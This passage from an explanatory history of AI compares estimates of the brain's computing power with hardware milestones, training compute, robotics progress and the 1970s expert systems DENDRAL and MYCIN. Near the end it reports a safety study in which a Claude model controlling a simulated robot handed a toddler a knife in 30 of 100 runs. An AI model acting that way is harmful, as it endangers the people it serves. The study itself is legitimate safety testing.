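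Carlsmith's limit method instead derives an upper limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least Boltzmann's constant × temperature × the natural logarithm of 2 in energy, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary arithmetic operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal conventional computer running on the same power as the brain could therefore do at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations a second.

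This is not a strict limit on the computing needed to match a brain. A machine can in principle do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and the brain's basic operations might each be worth more than one FLOP. But the brain seems far too wasteful to be doing either on a large scale. A typical spike in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. In 1976 Moravec calculated that the brain was about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows, even using his generous figure of 40 × 10¹² bits a second.

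Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, suggested a lower ceiling based on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as one FLOP. That would put the requirement below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The fourth method is based on how fast the brain moves information. Christiano estimated that it sends about 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances and 10¹¹ between nearby neurons. The V100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, moves 10 to 300 times more data and does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the balance between moving data and calculating is similar in brains and chips, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

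AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It counted each spike through a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they can follow per second, so at that ratio the brain would do 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two comparisons differ by a factor of at least 100, mostly because they use different machines and measures. Carlsmith had not checked either in detail and put little weight on them.

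### The cost of a detailed copy

The figures rise enormously if a computer has to reproduce the brain's biology as well as its abilities. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular brain. Carlsmith reports their figures for several levels of detail:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
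| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry inside cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between individual spikes and the chemistry inside cells. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Estimates of the computing required across that range differ by a factor of ten million, and they are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the figure for individual spikes did not fit the method used for the other rows, which would apparently make it about 10¹⁹.

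### The estimates compared

| Date | Author | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Moravec | Neurons × switching speed | 4 × 10¹³ (bits) |
| 1989 | Merkle | Synapses × firing rate | 10¹⁶ |
| 1989 | Merkle | Energy cost of spikes | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1998 | Moravec | Retina, scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Synapses × firing rate × bits per signal | 10¹⁷ |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Connections × calculation rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
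| 2005 | Kurzweil | Simulation of a particular personality, upper bound | 10¹⁹ |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation at different levels of detail | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ |
| 2019 | Drexler | AI systems matched to parts of the brain | 10¹⁵ is enough |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Synapses, firing decisions and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Physical limit on erasing bits | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

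Some authors counted bits or signals, and others counted arithmetic operations. Leaving aside the estimates based on emulation or physical limits, most of the results still fall within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he stressed that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. He also warned that the experts he reached were probably more inclined to accept low estimates than the field as a whole.

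The experts disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. Some started with simple models that had worked in a few cases and wanted evidence that the brain needs anything more. Others started from the brain's full biological complexity and would leave a detail out of a model only if there was evidence that this was safe. Neither side can easily get the evidence it wants, because neuroscientists cannot yet record all of a neuron's inputs at once and often do not know what task a group of neurons is performing.

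### Does one neuron do the work of a whole network?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses at length. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron would respond to its inputs. They needed a network with seven layers to do this accurately. When they removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. So the difficulty came mainly from the way these receptors make signals interact in the dendrites.

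The seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Running one for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

That multiplication probably overstates the requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper bound and expected that a smaller one might do as well. The network predicted the exact timing of spikes and the voltage between spikes, which the brain may not need. It also imitated a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how closely such models match living cells.

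The brain's energy use also suggests that 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is too high. At that rate, the brain would have to get about ten operations out of every molecule of ATP, while Christiano thought it needed at least ten molecules for one operation. A network that imitates a neuron can easily use far more arithmetic than the neuron's useful work requires, just as a supercomputer predicts a hurricane with calculations that don't take place in the hurricane.

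As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work.

There is a simpler argument that dendrites add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one threshold-like step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten dendrite branches each apply such a step to 100 inputs before the neuron combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these steps than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond while spikes arrive only about once a second. A hundred branches could then increase the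 computation about a hundredfold, enough to move an estimate from the middle of Carlsmith's range to the top.

### Memory and moving data

All of Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice, this may be harder to achieve than the arithmetic speed itself. Moravec allowed one byte for the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes in total. He noted that this matched his speed estimate, since computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out per second.

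The V100 broke with that pattern, as it does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s but has only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory, or more than 3,000 operations a second for each byte. Ten of these chips would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 chips, at least 300 times as many. Cheaper, slower storage could hold much of the data, but the computer would have to fetch it in time.

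When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program recalculated the wiring at every time step. Extra arithmetic can replace memory in this way when a simple rule generates the wiring, but not when each synapse holds something the brain has learned.

### Does a computer have to copy the brain?

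Estimates based on counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate how much computing it does. Carlsmith illustrated this with the V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate that it does 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times too high, because each useful operation requires many transistors working together.

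Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns. This may be because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A computer with reliable parts might be able to track the ten patterns and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith found such arguments for lower estimates of the brain's computing more convincing than the arguments for higher ones, although he could not say how much computing these shortcuts would save.

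Some tasks need far less computing than the brain uses for them. A person who multiplies two large numbers mentally uses a great many spikes to do what a computer does in a single operation. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second. Carlsmith thought that recognising objects was a fairer test, because evolution did not shape the brain to multiply large numbers.

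So the estimates describe an amount of computing that is probably enough, but a cleverer program might need much less. Carlsmith compared the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by studying an existing bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use half as many. The estimates are therefore consistent with McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough.

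A brain-sized computer would also be of little use without the right program. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even if each neuron required the large amount of computation that Beniaguev and colleagues found, simulating all of them would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one V100 can do. Yet as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

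## When did computers reach the brain's estimated capacity, and what could they then do?

People simulating the roundworm had a fast enough computer but lacked the right program. Most forecasts of human-level AI have still been forecasts of computer speed, because the price of computing fell steadily for decades and nobody could predict when researchers would have the ideas they needed.

### How the forecasts moved

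Moravec revised his forecast several times and described the changes in 2004. He began in the 1970s with a rough count of the brain's switching operations and imagined a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. By the end of the decade he realized that nobody would pay for one. By the mid-1980s he doubted that AI researchers would even get a supercomputer, so he asked when an affordable computer would be fast enough. His estimate of the required speed also rose, first when he based it on the retina and again when he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons.

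| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories put in | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

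The date when computers were expected to reach the brain's estimated capacity slipped by about 46 years in a quarter of a century, mostly because the assumed budget shrank. According to a chart Moravec published in 1998, the computing power a dollar buys had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, and more recently every 10. At those rates, a hundredfold rise in the required speed delays the date by 7 to 13 years, and cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 delays it by 20 to 40 years.

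His 2004 recollection differs a little from *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which he published the third forecast. In the book, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030.

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that if computers kept improving at the usual rate, the fastest would reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and his own higher figure of 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. He argued that superhuman AI would probably follow within the first third of the century. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that a supercomputer would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by about 2010, and a $1,000 computer by about 2020. He expected a machine to pass Turing's test by 2029. In 2024 he still predicted that people would merge with AI by 2045, according to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With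 AI*.

### When the hardware arrived

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. The table below shows the year its top machine passed each speed and the year chips with the same rated speed went on sale.

| Operations per second | Largest supercomputer (64-bit numbers) | Single AI chip | Graphics card for about $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2005, Blue Gene/L | 2017, Nvidia V100 (16-bit) | 2018 to 2020 (16-bit) |
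| 10¹⁵ | 2008, Roadrunner | 2022, Nvidia H100 (16-bit) | 2025 (4-bit) |
| 10¹⁶ | 2011, K computer | 2025, Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (4-bit) | not yet |
| Speed by 2026 | at least 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | up to 5 × 10¹⁶ (4-bit) | about 10¹⁵ (4-bit) |

The columns are not directly comparable, because multiplying short numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying long ones. An H100 does about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Also, the supercomputer speeds are measurements, while the chip speeds are the manufacturer's theoretical maximum, and some of the 4-bit ratings assume that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Short numbers are probably fair for comparisons with the brain, since Moravec allowed one byte, or 8 bits, for the strength of a synapse.

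Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. The first supercomputer on the list to reach 10¹² was built for an American weapons laboratory in 1997, about 20 years after he had predicted that this kind of effort would take 20 years. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and got more than 10¹³, six years ahead of the date in *Mind Children*. Graphics cards costing under $1,000 passed 10¹³ in 2017, 13 years ahead of his forecast. Bostrom was right about both his dates, since the top supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Kurzweil's date for supercomputers was about three years too early, and $1,000 machines are still more than ten times too slow to meet his forecast, even on 4-bit numbers.

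Memory fell short of Moravec's 1998 forecast of a home computer with 10¹⁴ bytes and 10¹⁴ operations a second. A $1,000 graphics card in 2025 had about 16 billion bytes, roughly one six-thousandth of the forecast amount.

### What machines could do when each threshold fell

In 2005, when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain, no computer could hold a conversation or reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. In one of that year's best AI results, five driverless vehicles, each carrying a few ordinary processors, finished a 132-mile race through the Nevada desert. In 2008 Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵, the speed that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, and nothing in AI changed as a result. In 2011, the year of the K computer, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on a machine rated at about 8 × 10¹³. Watson could not do much else without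 extensive reprogramming.

In 2008, nobody knew of an existing program that would have produced something like a person if run on Roadrunner. This counts against the strongest version of the hardware explanation, that only speed was missing, though Moravec did not hold it. He had predicted in 1998 that no one would use machines costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any human can do when physicists needed them for simulations. Blue Gene/L and Roadrunner both went to nuclear weapons laboratories, which fits his prediction.

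Moravec's own version concerned the machines that AI researchers could afford to experiment on. In 1998 he listed what vision programs had managed at each speed. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track complex grey patches, as smart bombs did, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. At about 100 MIPS, programs that learned from examples also began to beat hand-written ones, because they had too many adjustable settings for a programmer to tune. Computers costing about $1,000 reached 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2018 and 2020, and fluent language models appeared at about the same time. The timing fits Moravec's version, but those models did not run on one cheap graphics card, and training them took vastly more computing than such a card could supply.

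### From running compute to training compute

Almost all the early forecasts covered only the compute needed to run a system and left out the compute a learning system also needs for training. The brain also offers a rough yardstick for training compute. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or a little over thirty years.

Roadrunner, which was as fast as a brain by this estimate, would have needed thirty years to do as much calculation as a thirty-year-old's brain has done. A computer would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do it in three months. The fastest supercomputer reached that speed in 2018, ten years after Roadrunner. By late 2022, about 130 H100 chips could do it at their rated speed, or perhaps 300 in practice, since training rarely uses more than half of a chip's rated speed.

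Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He expected robot makers to train their programs on factory supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the computer in each robot, then copy the results into every robot they sold. A thousand times his figure for the brain is 10¹⁷, close to the speed just calculated. But he did not work out how long the training would take, and his dates are for the computer in the robot.

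The largest language models passed the lifetime figure in 2021 and 2022.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Thirty-year human lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023; outside estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Largest runs by 2026 | more than 10²⁶ | more than 100 |

GPT-3 could write a convincing news story but often failed at arithmetic with numbers of more than a few digits. PaLM could explain jokes and solve many school mathematics problems. Neither could do the work of an adult, although both could state far more facts than any adult can. Still, capacity and ability matched much better than in 2005 or 2008, when computers reached the brain's estimated speed but had hardly any general abilities.

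The comparison is weak evidence. Carlsmith's range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a lifetime could come to anything from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Training runs passed the bottom of that range before GPT-3 and the top only around 2025. The lifetime figure also leaves out whatever evolution has built into the brain. The training calculation explains why fast computers were not enough in 2008, but so does the lack of methods such as the Transformer, which appeared in 2017.

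### Forecasts from biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of comparison to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that such a system might need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times the central estimate for the brain, because human designs would probably be less efficient than evolved ones.

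She then estimated the training compute from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation done in a human lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, which she adjusted upwards because machines seemed to learn less efficiently than children. The highest was all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimates in between were based on how much data neural networks of a given size seemed to need. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, the evolution anchor 10%, and the neural-network estimates most of the rest.

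Finally, she projected how much training compute a developer could buy each year, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. The projected amount reached the middle of her estimates in about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, criticized the method in 2021. His main objection was that brains and computers use compute differently, so knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, he argued, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also observed that 2050 was about thirty years away, and that forecasters had always put human-level AI about that far off.

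A conventional supercomputer that does 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule needs 200 kilowatts to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the brain's power. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, does 10¹⁵ very low-precision operations a second on about 250 watts, or 12 times the brain's power. If algorithms differ in efficiency as much as these machines do, the number of operations a brain uses could be a very poor guide to the number an AI needs.

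But there was already some evidence that brains and machines don't differ quite that much. Carlsmith's estimate from image-recognition networks was close to the estimates from counting synapses. Modern networks also learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, as brains seem to, so they are fairer to compare with brains than the hand-written programs of the 1970s were. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, defended the anchors more modestly. He agreed that they could not pinpoint when transformative AI would arrive, but thought they were useful for setting rough limits on the date, for instance by showing that the technology was likely this century.

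Other replies concerned Yudkowsky's portrayal of Moravec as having wrongly predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Readers pointed out that in *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a sufficiently fast supercomputer by 2010. In the same book, he predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028.

Cotra's weakest assumption turned out to be her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, or reduce it about fourfold in five years. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the actual improvement at two to six times a year, or between 32 and almost 8,000 times in five years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because hers concerned a system that did not exist yet, but a gap this large would bring her date forward by many years. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate to 2040. Yudkowsky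 was therefore right that the required compute is not a fixed quantity that can be derived from biology. Capabilities did grow with training compute, as Cotra expected, and her framework made it possible to identify which assumption had failed.

### Moravec's verdict in 2026

After about two decades of public silence, Moravec agreed to see a journalist in April 2026. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, describes him at 77 as a retired spectator who spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT. He thought AI was developing roughly as he had predicted and that the rest would not take long. He also said his disagreement with McCarthy over computer speed was the main reason he wrote his books.

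Moravec had not expected this to happen through neural networks. In the 1980s he imagined that engineers would design the parts of an artificial mind one by one and decide what each could do. Geoffrey Hinton was then developing modern neural networks down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec thought Hinton's networks copied the look of the brain without anyone understanding how it worked, and compared them to the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult. According to 虎嗅网, other researchers had dismissed Moravec's reliance on computing power for much the same reason.

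In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of questions for an interviewer, Gwern (2026), a pseudonymous writer on AI, called the 1988 forecast of 10¹³ operations a second for $1,000 "remarkably accurate". The language model GPT-5.5 Pro suggested asking which part of the forecast was right and which was right by accident. Moravec was right about the price of computing. It is harder to tell whether he was right about cheap computing leading to intelligence or right only by accident, because he expected this to happen through methods that mostly failed, although he did expect learning to matter more as machines got faster.

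### Why robots came last

Moravec is now known mostly for his 1988 observation that computers already did well at chess and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point in 1994 when he wrote that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". The Atlantic's *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* (2023) includes both versions and calls the idea Moravec's paradox.

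Moravec argued that sight and movement feel effortless, even though they use most of the brain, because evolution had improved them over hundreds of millions of years. He thought arithmetic and logic feel hard because we do them badly, although they need very little computing. In 1998 he described human abilities as a landscape being flooded as computers improved. Arithmetic was already under water, and chess soon would be. He expected movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction to be flooded last, in about fifty years.

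Moravec expected robots to match the abilities of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a person in 2040. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, had already recorded his forecast of universal robots capable of complex work by 2010. The hardware he predicted arrived early, but the robots were late, and homes in 2010 had only simple robot vacuum cleaners. According to 虎嗅网, Moravec considers his current vacuum cleaner the first to do what he hoped for in the 1980s.

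Conversation also came earlier in the sequence than Moravec expected. He had ranked social interaction among the hardest human abilities for computers to match, but language models could talk, write programs and solve mathematical problems years before a robot could clear a table.

In autumn 2026 the same language models began to control robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It did this well after five attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot tests into one index. By November general language models held the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. The firm had also followed five tests since January 2025, counting the tasks in which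 the best system succeeded in four or more of every five attempts. That share grew from 17% to 25% over a year, then reached 43% within the next three months.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows which abilities were still missing. The firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It played melodies on a toy piano, added numbers on an abacus and fitted a part onto a moving cart without any mistakes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack, and none of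 them got any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots do better when the job is narrow. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid used it to pick metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order, with 96% success. The company did not disclose the number of trials or how long each one took (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Results on household tasks were more mixed. The new model closed a toolbox 93% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026). The earlier model had never managed either task.

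Slow onboard computers are no longer a convincing explanation for these failures. Since 2025 Nvidia has sold a robot computer rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, twenty times Moravec's figure for a whole human brain. It has about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes of memory, far less than he thought necessary, but the models in these tests could run in data centres with much more memory.

Lack of data explains more, because language models learned from text already on the internet, and there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the designer of a set of difficult robot tests says that people commonly teach a robot by steering it through the same task hundreds of times. Robots with only cameras learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter once their makers supplied enough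 demonstrations, though he had assumed that both tasks would require a sense of touch.

Perception remains difficult even for models that can work out what they should do. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the same everyday situations in writing and through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. They also found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which fits Moravec's view that seeing is harder than reasoning.

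Speed still matters in one respect, because a robot has to act before the world changes. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes the RoboColiseum simulation, in which one group of tasks took a language model 32.5 minutes on average, and 58 minutes without feedback on how far its movements had missed. Moravec's camera-guided vehicle at Stanford stood still for 10 to 15 minutes at a time while the computer planned the next metre of movement.

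## Why did many researchers decide that programs knew too little?

While Moravec was asking for faster computers in the 1970s, many of his colleagues came to think that programs failed because they contained too little knowledge of their subjects. Their main evidence was the poor record of general problem-solvers, programs intended to work on any problem described in the right form. The best known was the General Problem Solver (GPS), by Newell, Shaw and Simon.

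### The combinatorial explosion

The most damaging account of that record came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluid flow. Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion of AI before funding more research, and Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The Council published his survey, with comments from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

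Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine a program's facts grows much faster than the number of facts. For example, 100 facts form 161,700 different groups of three, while 1,000 facts form about 166 million. A program that tries every group of three therefore has about a thousand times as much work when it has ten times as many facts. Lighthill wrote that in theorem-proving, where programs search for mathematical proofs, the explosion quickly cancelled any advantage from faster computers. Shannon's chess program had the same difficulty looking further ahead.

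Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when their builders put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem. A program by Terry Winograd could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but even this took a large computer, and the conversation was slow. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from being extended to wider subjects. He concluded that researchers were no closer to a general-purpose program than before.

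British scientists outside the field lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Before the report, researchers at Edinburgh had been pressing for a DEC10, a computer from the same family as Moravec's PDP-10.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He admitted that some of them had been too optimistic about general methods, and that predictions based on GPS had failed. Lighthill treated the need for detailed knowledge as a setback, because it meant that people were supplying the intelligence. McCarthy thought it showed that the real scientific problem was how to represent knowledge of the world inside a program. He wrote that most researchers expected to need progress on representation before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

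### Power or knowledge

Four years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert (1977) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that the field had moved from a power strategy to a knowledge strategy. The power strategy is to look for new kinds of computers, or better methods of search and deduction, that help equally with every subject. The knowledge strategy is to look for better ways to express and use many particular kinds of knowledge. They favoured the knowledge strategy because a decade of work with uniform search had produced programs that were hopelessly inefficient on complex problems.

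Researchers found a simple example in language. In "John tickled the girl with the feather", most people assume that John used the feather. If the sentence ends "with the funny nose", even a five-year-old assumes that the nose belongs to the girl. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program that only analyses grammar cannot work out which meaning is intended in each, however fast it runs. The child can, because she knows that feathers are good for tickling and noses are not.

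Goldstein and Papert accepted that vision and speech needed faster machines with more memory, but denied that hardware was the fundamental difficulty. Drawing on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, they argued that a young child already has the biological equipment for intelligence and becomes more capable by acquiring knowledge. This is a reasonable account of how a child differs from an adult, but it does not show that a computer of 1977 had a child's equipment. Moravec estimated that such a computer had about a millionth of that equipment.

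These researchers also used the word "knowledge" broadly, to cover facts about a subject, general ways of solving problems and even knowledge of how to learn. General methods are algorithms, so they were partly saying that programs lacked algorithms.

### What DENDRAL seemed to show

DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started at Stanford in the mid-1960s, did the most to persuade people that programs knew too little. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history of the Stanford work, calls it the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods. DENDRAL helped chemists find the structure of unknown compounds. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample and measures the fragments, and the program searched for arrangements of atoms that would explain the measurements.

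Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated its success with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). Each new source of knowledge left the program with fewer structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
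| Basic chemical principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

They wrote that someone might get the same gain from hardware by building a machine with 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995. In 1965, researchers could already ask chemists how they avoided the search.

The table combines bonding rules, which apply to every compound, with NMR data, which are a second laboratory measurement of the particular sample. The first four rows together cut the list only about fortyfold, while the last cuts it a millionfold. A chemist needed the rules to interpret the NMR data, but could not have used them to pick out the right structure without that data.

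### One MYCIN rule, step by step

MYCIN applied the lessons of DENDRAL to medicine. It was an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored rules, and it advised doctors on antibiotics. Its builders at Stanford kept the medical rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that applied them. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules.

Van Melle (1978) gives rule 36 as an example in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, the program concludes with a certainty of 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. Certainties run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

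Suppose that a laboratory has grown an unidentified organism from a patient's blood.

1. The program needs the organism's identity, so it retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity. Rule 36 is one of them.
2. It asks the doctor for the result of the stain. The doctor types "Gram-negative", which counts as certain, or 1.
3. It asks about the shape. The doctor answers "rod" but adds an 8 out of 10 to show some doubt, so the program stores 0.8.
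4. The doctor does not know whether the organism needs oxygen. The program looks for other rules that can settle this, and they conclude with a certainty of 0.7 that it grows without oxygen.
5. The program takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.6. It records *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.42.
6. It tries the remaining rules, which may strengthen this conclusion or support other organisms.

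If the doctor had said that the organism was round, the program would have dropped the rule at once. This method is called backward chaining, because the program starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts that would support it. It also makes the program's questions easy to explain. When a doctor replies to a question by typing "why", the program displays the rule it is checking.

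MYCIN could recommend treatment before it had definitely identified the organism. In van Melle's sample consultation, four organisms remained possible after about fifty questions, and the program recommended a single drug, gentamicin, that covered all four.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. This time a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. MYCIN received the same information, and the comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

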